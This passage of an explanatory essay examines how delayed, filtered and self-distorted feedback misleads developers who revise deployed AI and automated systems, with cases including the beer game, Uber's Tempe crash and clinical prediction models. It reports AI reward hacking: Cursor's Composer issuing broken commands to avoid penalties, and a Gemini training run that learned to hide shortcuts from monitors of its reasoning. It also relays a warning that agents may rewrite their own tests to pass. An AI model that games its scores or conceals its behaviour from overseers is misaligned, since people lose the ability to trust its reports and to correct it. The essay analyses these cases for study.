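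2 sin(ω/2) sin(ωt + ω/2) = k cos(ωt − ωd)

The two sides can match at every release only if ω = π/(2d+1) and k = 2 sin(ω/2), which restates the limit above. A full swing then takes 4d + 2 releases. When d is 6 and releases come every two weeks, that is 26 releases, or one year. Engineers could easily mistake such a swing for a seasonal effect.

The overshoot happens because the engineers ignore corrections they have released but whose effects they can't yet see. If they remembered that they had already lowered the setting by 5 points, they would subtract 5 from the reported error of 10 and correct only the remaining 5. They could then make strong corrections safely, whatever the delay. This works for a setting whose effect they know in advance, but after retraining a neural network, they don't know how much of the fault they have removed until the missing evidence arrives.

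### How people learn when results come late

People tend to give their pending corrections too little weight, even when they have a record of them. John Sterman of MIT showed this with the beer game (Sterman 1987, *Modeling Managerial Behavior*), in which four players run the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory of a simulated beer business. Each week, every player orders beer from the next one up the chain, and it arrives several weeks later. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and an unfilled order for a case costs a dollar. Customers buy four cases a week at first and eight from week 5. Only the retailer sees these orders, and the players may not confer.

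Sterman analysed 11 games, with 44 players in total, whose records had no serious accounting errors. On average, teams' costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule simulated with the same information. Customer demand never exceeded eight cases a week, but factory orders peaked at an average of 32.

He then estimated how much weight each player gave to beer on order, compared with beer in stock. A player who took full account of pending orders would score 1, and one who ignored them until they arrived would score 0. The average was 0.34, and only five players scored above two thirds. Sterman compares underweighting pending orders to a hungry diner ordering another dinner every time the waiter passes. One factory manager scored 0 and ordered about two thirds of the apparent shortfall each week. This player's orders peaked at 50 cases a week, and stock later reached 69 cases. Another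 factory manager took full account of pending orders, corrected about a third of the shortfall each week, and damped the swings coming from the distributor.

Most players blamed the customers. When Sterman asked them to sketch customer demand, most drew a large rise followed by a collapse, and few suggested that their own orders had caused the swings. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, found that the swings persisted even when every player knew the distribution of demand. Engineers who see their fleet's braking swing from too much to too little might likewise blame traffic or the weather.

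Fu and Gonzalez found in *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making* that practice does help. Twenty people played the distributor in 20 games of 52 weeks each, with a computer in the other roles. The average cost fell from 372 in the first game to 153 in the eleventh and 91 in the last, and players who thought aloud mentioned pending orders about three times as often by the end. In a second experiment, they removed most of the irrelevant information from the screen but kept the pending orders, and the cost of the first game fell to 218.

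This suggests an easy precaution for developers, which is to always show whoever decides on the next change a list of those released but not yet evaluated. Developers will find it harder to improve with practice as Fu and Gonzalez's players did. The players made 1,040 decisions in a system whose delays and rules stayed the same, but a developer who waits 12 weeks for evidence sees the full results of about four rounds a year, on a product that keeps changing.

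Beer-game players know that there is a delay. *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, by Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, examines what happens when learners misjudge it. The paper simulates a manager who divides resources among three activities and tries to find the most productive split. It tests four learning methods, from repeating what had worked to a statistical method that was given the mathematical form of the right answer. Without delays, the four methods achieved between 94% and almost 100% of the best possible output after 240 periods. A random split achieved 74.5%.

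The researchers then delayed the effect of the most important activity by up to 16 periods, while the simulated manager still assumed that it worked immediately. As the delay grew, all four methods eventually did worse than the random split. Many runs also settled on a poor split and stopped exploring. *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning* (2009), the published version of the study, reports that all four methods reliably found the best split when the delay was short and the manager assessed it correctly. Delay did harm mainly because the manager credited results to the wrong decisions. A developer who assumes a four-week delay when the real one is 12 weeks would make the same mistake by crediting this month's crash figures to a release that had not yet affected them.

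Experiments on people show a similar effect. In *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, 249 people ran a simulated service firm and could either keep labour costs low or invest in skilled staff. Investing was 50% more profitable in the long run but cost money up front. Participants who faced longer delays moved towards the low-cost strategy. The effect was clear but modest, as delay, noise and participants' backgrounds together explained only 3% to 7% of the variation in results. Rahmandad and Gary (2020), in *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, found that delays also led experienced managers to favour quick returns. The managers trusted their prior beliefs more than other participants, and did worse when those beliefs didn't fit the task.

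Even a very short delay can distort judgement. Cotet, Poensgen and Krajbich (2026), in *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback*, had people choose repeatedly between coloured or patterned options that earned points. Participants saw part of each option's score immediately and the rest after their next choice. Both parts counted equally towards their pay, which they received at the end, but participants gave the immediate part 2.4 times as much weight as the delayed part in one study and 1.4 times as much in another. The bias grew as they gained experience. Participants in the first study chose the better option 88% of the time when the immediate scores favoured it, but 53% of the time when those scores favoured the worse option. If engineers share this bias, they will give a month of falling hard stops too much weight relative to the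 injury figures that arrive later.

### What theory says about learning algorithms

Delay slows a computer's learning even if it keeps perfect records of pending results. In the theory of online learning, an algorithm makes a decision in each round and then learns how good it was. If results arrive six rounds late, a simple remedy is to run seven copies of the algorithm in rotation, so that each copy gets the result of its last decision before its next turn. Each copy then learns from only one round in seven. In the worst case, where conditions can change in any way, the system needs about seven times as many rounds to reach the same average performance.

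Delay does much less harm when the environment is stable, because the algorithm can pool all past results and lacks only the latest six. The delay therefore worsens its total performance by a roughly fixed amount, which matters less over time. These findings assume that each result can be matched to the decision that produced it, which is often not the case for crashes and revisions.

Learning is still harder when earlier decisions affect what later ones can achieve. *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning* reports from computational experiments that, in this case, complexity grows exponentially with the length of the delay. For example, if a company chooses among three options at each release and its last six choices are still taking effect, it has 3⁶, or 729, combinations to tell apart.

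### More changes with the same amount of checking

Producing changes faster makes the overlap worse unless checking also speeds up. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) makes this argument about chip design, where AI agents can now write and revise circuit descriptions within minutes. It distinguishes the time to produce a candidate design, the time to build a case for accepting it, and the time to make or observe something physical. Agents can shorten the first without shortening the others. They may then produce more candidates than the simulation computers, proof tools and engineers can examine, so that fewer changes are accepted even as the number of candidates rises.

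If engineers propose four changes a week and a team can check five, the team can check each one promptly. If AI tools raise the number of proposals to 20 a week, the backlog grows by 15 a week. After ten weeks, 150 changes are waiting, and a new one would wait 30 weeks. Accepted changes would stay at five a week in this example, but they would fall if the checkers had to spend time sorting the backlog or if changes went stale while they waited.

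Commercial pressure may tempt a company to check less and release more often. Releasing every two days instead of every two weeks would raise the number of unjudged revisions from 6 to 42, as in the table above. AI can do some of the checking, but it cannot shorten the wait for interval cancers to appear. Wang also warns that different agents may share the same mistaken assumptions, and that an agent may rewrite its own test until its design passes.

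Developers could benefit from candidates that take little effort to produce if they were more selective about which ones to check. A team that can check five changes a week gains from choosing the best five of 20, provided it can rank them with little effort and reasonably well. Wang recommends choosing the most informative checks within a fixed budget and measuring the time until a change is accepted, instead of counting candidates. His paper offers an argument and a worked example, without measurements of real projects, but the arithmetic applies wherever checking is the bottleneck.

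### Proxy measures

If confirmed outcomes come too late, developers have to rely on earlier signals, but there is little evidence on how well most methods of monitoring a deployed system hold up over time. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of ways to monitor, audit and document AI systems. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer evaluated them in realistic settings or over long periods.

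Near misses can serve as a proxy for crashes, and if a fleet has 100 of them for every crash, they give a developer far more data, far sooner. But the proxy is reliable only if the new version turns near misses into crashes at the same rate as the old one. Suppose a revision halves the number of near misses but reacts later in those that remain, so that one in 40 becomes a crash instead of one in 100. Crashes would rise by 25% even though near misses fell. A good correlation between the two across past versions doesn't rule this out, because the revision may have changed the relationship.

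Something similar has happened in breast screening, though without the harm. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* measured how often two versions of the same software gave their highest risk score to mammograms of women who had cancer. For cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the figure rose from 87.1% with the old version to 93.5% with the new one. For interval cancers, which surface later, it was 45.0% with the old version and 44.5% with the new one. A developer who looked only at the cancers found at screening would have reported a clear improvement and missed that the software was no better at picking out interval cancers.

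Hospitals can also extract labels from radiology reports. A radiologist usually writes a report within hours or days of a scan, and software can search the text for a diagnosis and compare it with the AI system's output. Even if the extraction is accurate, this works only if the report agrees with what doctors eventually confirm, especially in cases where the AI system and the radiologist differ. The radiologist must also have written the report without seeing the system's output, or the comparison will partly measure the system's agreement with itself. Reports also omit cancers that radiologists can't see on the scan. In 82 of the 119 interval cancers that Subelack and colleagues studied, radiologists found no sign of cancer even when they looked again, so labels taken from the original reports would have counted those women as healthy.

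Training a system directly on a proxy can also teach it to improve the proxy without improving the outcome. This happened with Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which carries out longer tasks than Tab. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that Cursor can release an improved version as often as every five hours, using signals from users who typically respond within an hour. At first, Cursor discarded cases in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written.

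The company fixed the first problem by counting broken commands as failures. It noticed the second through monitoring and changed the scoring. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, so each such trick effectively becomes a bug report. That is reasonable for a coding assistant, whose users can see when it isn't doing what they asked. The patients and pedestrians in the other examples may have no way of noticing. Jackson and colleagues also expect feedback to become slower but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will be judging finished work.

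### Shadow running and replay

Shadow running avoids exposing real people to an untested version. Disagreements between the new and old versions appear immediately, but somebody still has to find out which version was right, and the comparison misses any mistake that both make.

The results carry over to real use only if the new version's actions don't affect the inputs that follow. A mammogram stays the same whatever score the software gives it, but a car's actions change what its cameras record next. If the old version drives on where the new one would have braked, every later image comes from a car that didn't brake. The engineers learn that the new version would have braked, but not whether the car behind would then have hit it.

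The ride-hailing company Lyft faced the same difficulty with a system that assigns drivers to passengers and updates itself as results come in. Each assignment moves a driver across the city, which changes the assignments possible next. According to Behdin and colleagues, Lyft tested the new system extensively in live operation by switching between it and the old one before releasing it worldwide.

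Where actions don't affect inputs, developers can also replay stored cases whose outcomes they already know. The comparison of the two mammography versions did this. The researchers didn't have to wait years for interval cancers to appear, because the women in their archive had already received their diagnoses. Replay can remove most of the delay for a new version if the developer didn't train it on the same images and the archive still resembles today's patients and scanners. Replay can't show how radiologists would behave when they saw the new scores.

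### Simulation

Simulation lets the new version act and shows the consequences within minutes. Its results can replace real ones if the simulated world produces the same failures, for the same reasons and about as often. This is easiest when the system's surroundings are software. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor can simulate a programmer's computer much more faithfully than a robot's surroundings can be simulated, but that the person using the computer is harder to model. Driverless cars have both problems, since a simulator has to reproduce wet tarmac and the behaviour of the driver behind.

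Robotics offers some evidence of the gap. Behdin and colleagues report that robots trained purely in simulation often fail in the real world, because friction, camera images, response times and wear differ from their simulated versions. They also cite work that cut the real-world attempts needed to train a robot to grasp objects from 580,000 to 5,000, which still left thousands of attempts to run on a real robot.

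Developers can test a simulator by comparing its past predictions with what later happened in the field. For rare injuries, they have to wait until the injuries occur, and the comparison then covers the software versions that were on the road at the time. A simulator that predicted last year's failures well may still miss a new kind of failure in this year's software.

### Staged release

A staged release, such as the plastic-bag company's trial on 50 of its 500 cars, limits how many people can be harmed but doesn't produce evidence any faster. It therefore protects people only if each stage lasts longer than it takes for feedback about the harm to arrive.

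A four-week stage can reveal needless braking, but if a harm takes 12 weeks to show up, the company will have extended the release to every car before it sees the first case. Waiting 12 weeks at each of four stages would take 48 weeks, and with a release every two weeks, 24 revisions would be in the process at once.

A developer could respond by sorting changes according to how quickly their possible harms would show. A change to the screen that greets passengers can go out in days, whereas one that affects when the car ignores an object should go out slowly. This requires predicting what harms a change could cause, and that is difficult after retraining a neural network.

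The first group must also resemble the rest of the fleet. Testing cars in a dry suburb reveals little about how the new version will behave in snow. The company could send the first 50 cars to the windiest streets, where they would encounter more plastic bags and produce evidence about them sooner. It would then have to adjust for the difference before applying their results to the other 450.

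## How field data are filtered and distorted before anyone judges them

Sending the first 50 cars to the windiest streets would produce recordings of plastic bags sooner, but the cars would still save a recording only when they braked hard. That rule is one of several filters that determine which data reach the meeting where the company decides on its next change. Each filter can discard a real failure or let through something that only looks like one.

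### From the sensor to the meeting

Suppose the company's cars dangerously misjudge an object 1,000 times in a year. The table follows those cases through six steps. The percentages are invented, but none is especially pessimistic.

| Step | Possible error | Share that gets through | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors record the scene | Glare, dirt or darkness hides the object | 95% | 950 |
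| A trigger saves the recording | The car did nothing unusual, so it saves nothing | 60% | 570 |
| The car uploads a sample | The sample leaves the case out | 50% | 285 |
| Software filters the uploads | The filter scores a real failure as routine | 95% | 271 |
| A person labels the clip | The labeller mistakes a dog for a bag | 90% | 244 |
| An engineer sorts the labelled clips | The engineer dismisses a real fault as sensor noise | 80% | 195 |

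Then somebody prepares a summary. If it charts the 195 cases as hard stops per thousand miles, the managers will see an almost flat line and no mention of dogs.

Each step favours failures that are easy to recognise, so the surviving fifth of cases isn't a random sample that the company could multiply by five to estimate the total. If a car doesn't brake for a small white dog, the case can't pass the trigger, however good the later steps are. Engineers may also work on the wrong step. They focus on the software filter because they can test it on stored clips, whereas the trigger leaves no record of what it missed. But raising the software filter from 95% to 99% would bring only 8 more cases to the meeting, while raising the trigger from 60% to 80% would bring 65.

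Labels can be wrong even when everybody is careful. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* examined a model that predicts which patients will be readmitted to hospital, using records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Those records may miss readmissions to other hospitals. If the model correctly rated one of those patients as high-risk, the prediction would be counted as a false alarm.

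People can act on only a limited number of alerts, so the last filter is often a list of fixed length. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) examined how such a list changes when developers give a model laboratory results that only some patients have. In one experiment, the list held the 20% of hospital visits with the highest risk scores. With the lab results added, the list included more of the admitted patients who had them. Among admitted patients without lab results, the share on the list fell by 72% to 80% in each of the five racial groups, compared with a model retrained without the new data. Among those on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, it fell from 6.3% to 0.7%.

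The researchers also tried freezing the original model and adding a separate term for lab results. Patients without results kept their order relative to each other, but patients with results moved ahead of them, and the list still caught only 7.3% of the admitted patients without results. Checking only the model's scores for patients without results would not have revealed the problem.

### A million clips and a hundred failures

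Because real failures are rare, even an accurate filter can keep far more false alarms than failures. Suppose that 100 of a million clips show a real failure. A filter with a sensitivity of 95% keeps 95 of them and loses 5. If its specificity is 99%, it discards 99% of the 999,900 ordinary clips and keeps the other 1%, which adds about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of the clips it keeps show a real failure.

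In general, if a fraction π of clips show a failure, s is the sensitivity and c is the specificity, the share of flagged clips that matter is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)(1 − c))

When π is very small, the false alarms in the second term of the denominator far outnumber the true detections. At a minute per clip, a reviewer would need 168 hours, more than four working weeks, to watch the flagged clips and find 95 failures.

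The obvious response is to tighten the filter, and the number of failures this loses depends on how well the filter's scores separate failures from ordinary clips. For the next table, we assume that both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, positioned so that the filter's initial results match the figures above.

| Specificity | Failures kept | Failures lost | False alarms | Share of flagged clips that matter | Review time |
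|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99 | 1 | 50,000 | 0.2% | 835 hours |
| 99% | 95 | 5 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 168 hours |
| 99.9% | 81 | 19 | 1,000 | 7% | 18 hours |
| 99.99% | 60 | 40 | 100 | 38% | under 3 hours |

Reviewers would much prefer the bottom row, where more than a third of the clips are worth reviewing. But that setting discards the 40 failures with the lowest scores, usually those least like the failures the filter learned from. A tighter filter therefore tends to lose new kinds of failure first, and finding those is the best reason to collect field data.

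*Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) gives a real example of a filter, a model that predicts, before a clinical language-model system answers a question, whether the user will reject the answer. With a strict threshold, users rejected 88% of the answers it flagged, which is accurate enough for the system to decline to answer. With a loose threshold, it flagged 99% of the answers that users rejected, which suits an extra safety check that has little downside when it isn't needed. Switching between the two required no retraining, but no single threshold achieved both results.

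The same arithmetic makes the number of alarms a poor measure of progress. If a revision halves the real failures from 100 to 50, the number of alarms falls from about 10,094 to 10,047, or half a percent. If a wet month lowers the filter's specificity from 99% to 98.9%, the number rises by 1,000, which is ten times the original number of real failures. If both happened in the same month, an engineer tracking alarms would conclude that the system had got worse, even though real failures had halved.

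### The delay in Uber's test car

Developers also put filters inside the system itself, where a false alarm does more than waste a minute of someone's time. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed a woman walking a bicycle across a street at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car's software did with its data.

Radar first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. Over the next four seconds, the software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, switching between them several times. Each time it switched, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go. It therefore treated her as either stationary or traffic moving along the next lane, although its sensors had been tracking her across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian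 because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that she was in the car's path and that avoiding her would take harder braking than its design allowed. It then began what Uber called action suppression, holding off braking for one second, or until the operator took control, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. Uber told the investigators it had added this delay because it worried about false alarms, which could make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

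After the delay, 0.2 seconds remained before impact. The software still couldn't avoid the collision within its braking limits, and its designers had not programmed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. It sounded an alert and started to plan a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 mph.

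Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from her when the delay began. Tempe police determined that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Full braking from the start of the delay might just have avoided the collision, and would certainly have made it much slower. But removing the delay alone would not have allowed full braking, because the software also limited braking to 0.71 g and restricted how quickly it could build up. With both limits but no delay, the car would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph.

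So several design choices, each defensible alone, combined to withhold a correct alarm. Uber expected the operator to make up for them, but she was also an unreliable observer. In the 31.5 minutes the car spent moving on public roads before the crash, she looked down towards the centre console 34% of the time. Uber also relied on operators to report strange behaviour by touching a tablet once or twice while driving. When an operator isn't watching the road, a short list of reports may only mean that she or he noticed little.

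Uber's earlier records contained little warning of this kind of failure. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Between September 2016 and March 2018, the company recorded 37 other crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode. Another vehicle had hit the test car from behind in 25 of them, and the test car had not hit a pedestrian in any. A reader of this list would have worried more about sudden braking than about a failure to stop, although the NTSB doesn't link the rear-end crashes to needless braking.

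The dash-camera video was also misleading. The woman becomes visible in it only about two seconds before the collision, which suggests that no driver could have seen her much earlier. Investigators returned to the site at the same time of night and found that people could see considerably further than the video suggested.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when reclassifying it, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision.

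### Language models as alarm sorters

Uber's software had one second to check whether a hazard was real. Engineers who review records afterwards have more time but many more alarms. Kwon, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *AIVV*, tested whether language models could sort real faults from false alarms. They simulated an underwater vehicle performing three manoeuvres: hovering, sweeping back and forth to map the seabed, and a complex mission with irregular turns. They injected one fault into each manoeuvre, along with noise and gradual drift in a sensor.

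A conventional neural network first predicts the vehicle's heading and flags any reading that differs from the prediction by more than a set limit. The researchers set the limit to pass about 95% of normal readings, so roughly 20 of the 409 readings in each test would raise an alarm even if nothing were wrong. Sharp turns raise many more alarms. Three language models then examine each alarm. One compares the vehicle's behaviour with its written requirements, another assesses how severe the deviation is and whether the vehicle is recovering, and the third considers the detector's weaknesses. An alarm stands if at least two of the models vote for it.

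If they dismiss an alarm, two more language models choose an adjustment and apply it to a copy of the detector. If the copy no longer flags the reading, it replaces the original.

Kwon and colleagues ran each manoeuvre 75 times with different random noise. They counted the runs in which the system correctly identified the fault and dismissed the rest.

| System | Hovering | Mapping | Complex mission |
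|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| With the three language models | 99% | 80% | 73% |
| With adjustment of the detector as well | 100% | 89% | 93% |

The improvement is large, though the zeros in the first row exaggerate it. Even if the detector caught the faults, it could hardly succeed, because the manoeuvre was bound to cause some false alarms and the detector had no way to dismiss them. Accuracy on individual readings rose less, from 69% to 85% in the complex mission after adjustment, which still leaves about 60 of the 409 readings in each run misjudged.

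Every run also contained a fault, so the study doesn't measure how often the language models would report a fault that wasn't there. A real vehicle might complete thousands of missions without a fault, and the million-clip example shows how much the false alarm rate matters.

The rule for accepting an adjustment is a bigger concern. If the language models wrongly dismiss a real fault, the system tries an adjustment on the copy and keeps the change if the alarm stops. The detector may then ignore the same fault next time. In the complex mission, the system tried an average of 87 adjustments per run and kept nearly 11 of them.

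The results also depended on which language model did which job. The original arrangement of five models scored 100%. Kwon and colleagues tried four other arrangements of the same models. One scored 93%, but the other three scored between 44% and 56%, partly because some models produced output that the software couldn't read. A developer who replaced one of these models with a newer release would therefore not know the new filter's error rate.

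### Outcomes that nobody sees

The filters described so far remove existing records or cause them to be misread, but a system can also prevent evidence from being created. For example, a bank learns whether applicants repay only if its software approves their loans. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which the system's own decisions determine which cases receive a confirmed outcome.

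Suppose 1,000 people with irregular incomes apply for loans, and the software refuses 950 of them. Loan officers approve the other 50 because they know them to be reliable, and 2 of those 50 default. The bank then trains a new version on its repayment records, in which people with irregular incomes have a default rate of 4%. The new version therefore approves all 1,000, and the bank expects 40 defaults. If the 950 people refused earlier default at a rate of 20%, the bank will have 192 defaults instead.

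The opposite mistake, refusing people who would have repaid, is harder to discover. If the 950 would have repaid as reliably as anyone else, the bank will have no record of it. Because the bank finds out only about its bad approvals and corrects those in the next version, successive revisions can make the software steadily more cautious without anyone noticing the good borrowers it turns away.

### Predictions that change the data

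People may also act on a prediction in a way that changes the outcome. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts house prices and learns from purchases that it recommended. Suppose a house would otherwise sell for $300,000, but the model values it at $350,000, and the buyer and seller's reliance on that estimate moves the price 80% of the way towards it. The house sells for $340,000, so the developer records an error of $10,000 when the real error is $50,000.

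Retraining the model on the sale lowers its next estimate for a similar house to $340,000. That house sells for $332,000, so the recorded error falls to $8,000, while the real error is $40,000. The model improves, but at every stage it looks five times as accurate as it is.

Veprikov and colleagues treat the data at each step as a probability distribution, which the learning process transforms into the distribution for the next step. They prove conditions under which the model's measured errors shrink towards zero, and others under which they spread without limit. Experiments on two artificial data sets agreed with the theory. In this setting, errors can shrink towards zero because the world has come to match the predictions, so shrinking errors do not necessarily indicate success. The paper also cites research on predictive policing, in which software sends officers to certain areas, the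 officers record more incidents there, and the software learns from those records.

In medicine, as Nirujan and colleagues point out, a warning may lead to treatment, preventing the event that would have shown the warning was right. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 hospital patients, 100 will develop kidney injury if nobody intervenes. A model flags 200 patients, including 80 of the 100, so 40% of its alerts are correct. If doctors treat everyone it flags and the treatment prevents half of those 80 injuries, only 40 of the 200 flagged patients develop kidney injury, and the alerts appear to be 20% correct. The model's sensitivity also seems to fall, from 80% to 67%, because the 20 patients it missed now make up a third of the 60 remaining injuries.

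If the treatment prevented 90% of injuries, only 4% of alerts would look correct. A more effective treatment makes the model seem worse, so a hospital that judged the model by these figures might switch it off when it was doing the most good.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes four situations in which treatment distorts the record like this, from easiest to hardest. In the first, the hospital introduces a new treatment together with the model, so every patient who receives it was flagged. In the second, doctors already used the treatment and the model only encourages them to use it more. In the third, some patients who would once have received the treatment no longer do. In the fourth, a different warning tool or a new medical guideline also changes the care of patients the model did not flag. Most hospitals are probably in one of the harder situations.

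A harmful model can look accurate if its predictions change how patients are treated. Suppose a model predicts that certain cancer patients will gain little from intensive treatment, doctors withhold it, and the patients die. The deaths confirm the prediction, even if treatment would have saved some of them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows mathematically when a model can harm patients and still predict well after deployment. It also finds that if a model becomes less able to separate high-risk from low-risk patients, that may be a sign that the model is helping. A hospital therefore can't tell from accuracy alone whether a model has become worse, has started saving lives or has started causing deaths.

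### Retraining on altered data

Any of these distortions becomes more serious when a developer trains the next version on the altered data. If a model's warnings help doctors save most patients with early signs of kidney trouble, the records will show that such patients usually stay well. A model retrained on those records learns to treat the signs as harmless and stops giving the warnings.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023). They used the records of 130,000 critical-care admissions at hospitals in New York and Boston, according to OR Manager's *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (2023). They tested what happens to models that predict death and acute kidney injury when a hospital retrains one already in use, builds a new one after another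 has been in use, or uses two at once. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that models could impair both their own later performance and that of other models.

The effect on other models is less obvious, because a team developing a tool to predict deaths may not know that a kidney alert has been changing the records it trains on. The study is a simulation that relies on assumptions about how often doctors follow a prediction and how well their treatment works, so it shows how this can happen but doesn't measure how common it is.

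Public health researchers in Scotland met this problem when they built the fourth version of SPARRA, a score that estimates a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission, while family doctors could already see scores from the third. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* explains that replacing the old version is complicated because doctors may intervene when they see a high score. If a doctor acts on a high score and keeps a frail patient out of hospital, the new version learns that similar patients are at low risk. Once it replaces the old version, the doctor no longer sees a high score, so the extra help may stop, making the low estimate wrong.

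*Validation is not enough*, a more recent study, followed clinical systems after deployment. It found that they deteriorated gradually and that the decline often appeared first in their calibration, meaning how well their stated risks match what happens. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk and 35 of them fall ill, it is badly calibrated, even if it still ranks patients in the right order. Monitoring based only on the ranking, or dependent on confirmed outcomes, could miss the decline. The result held whether the researchers counted the first three, six or nine months as early deployment.

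### Fixing the reports instead of the errors

Developers can also damage their evidence by responding to it. In an example well known among AI alignment researchers, a software executive tired of error messages pays programmers when a change reduces the number of messages on a dashboard and docks their pay when a change increases it. The programmers fix some faults, but they often find it easier to remove the message. The software starts to fail silently, so the dashboard shows fewer messages even though customers are no better off.

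This can happen without any dishonesty. The executive rewards any change that lowers the count, so changes that hide errors spread along with changes that fix them. Stepwise revision then fails because nobody can correct a fault that no longer shows. Researchers have applied this example to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. The training removes faults that raters notice but also favours faults they overlook.

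Critics of the argument object that such training fixes some problems and hides others, so asking only whether the loop works or fails makes little sense. Each side is partly right. Suppose a system has 100 reported errors and 20 unreported ones. A revision fixes 50 of the reported errors and leaves another 30 in place but no longer reported. Reports fall by 80%, from 100 to 20, while the true total falls by 42%, from 120 to 70. The system has improved, as the critics would expect. But 50 of its 70 remaining errors are now unreported, compared with 20 of 120 at the start, and engineers have only 20 left to learn from.

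Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, the working-out that many language models produce before they answer. To explain why, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which the company accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task properly.

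Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common over the course of training. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Meanwhile, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, so anyone who monitored the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was disappearing. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459 for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start.

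The run was small and was not part of any model Google released. In a similar run without access to the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. Google could detect the change only because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. If it had also penalised the features it looked for in the solutions, the model might have learned to hide those too.

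### What it costs to check the filters

The simplest check on a filter is to review a random sample of what it discards. In the million-clip example, the filter discards about 990,000 clips, 5 of which show real failures. A reviewer who watched 1,000 of the discarded clips would have about a 0.5% chance of seeing a failure. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the company would have to review 45% of the discarded clips, which would take one person nearly four years.

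Random audits work much better when the filter discards a fault often. If the filter started discarding a fault that appears in 1 clip in 200, a sample of 600 would have a 95% chance of including an example. For rarer faults, reviewers can use importance sampling to choose more of the clips that the filter narrowly rejected, but they then learn less about failures that it scored as completely routine.

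A second source of reports can help estimate how many failures the filter misses. Suppose the filter found 80 failures in a year, and insurance claims revealed 20, of which the filter had caught 16, or 80%. If it caught the same share of all failures, there were about 100 in total. But failures that lead to claims are probably easier for the filter to catch, since a collision is hard to miss, so the true total is likely to be higher.

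Independent sensors help for the same reason. The Tempe investigators compared Uber's data on the car's motion with data from recorders installed by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, and the two matched. But Volvo's recorders kept only 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact. Volvo had also fitted the car with its own pedestrian detection system, but Uber switched it off while its own software was driving, so there was no independent data on detection of the woman in the road. Independent evidence requires a second system that keeps running and somebody to investigate each disagreement between the two systems.

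Where no second sensor exists, developers can compare models with each other. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) designed a method that uses disagreement between models to detect whether a change in incoming data has harmed accuracy. They tested it on standard benchmarks and a large set of hospital records. It needs no confirmed outcomes, so it could raise an alarm long before they arrive. Like shadow running, it misses mistakes that the models share.

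When a system's own decisions hide some outcomes, the most direct remedy is to make some decisions at random. The bank could approve 100 of the 950 refused applicants, chosen by lot. If their true default rate is 20%, this would estimate it to within about 8 percentage points, which is enough to show that the 4% in the bank's records is far too low. But about 20 of the 100 loans would default.

A hospital could similarly withhold a random sample of alerts from doctors, recording the predictions to learn what happens to those patients when no alert is shown. In the kidney example, every five alerts prevent one injury. Estimating the share of correct alerts to within 10 percentage points would require withholding about 92 alerts, which would lead to about 18 injuries that doctors could have prevented. That may be acceptable in a trial while nobody knows whether the alerts help, but it is very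 hard to justify once they are known to work. Nor would anyone let a car ignore one pedestrian in twenty to check the accuracy of its warnings.

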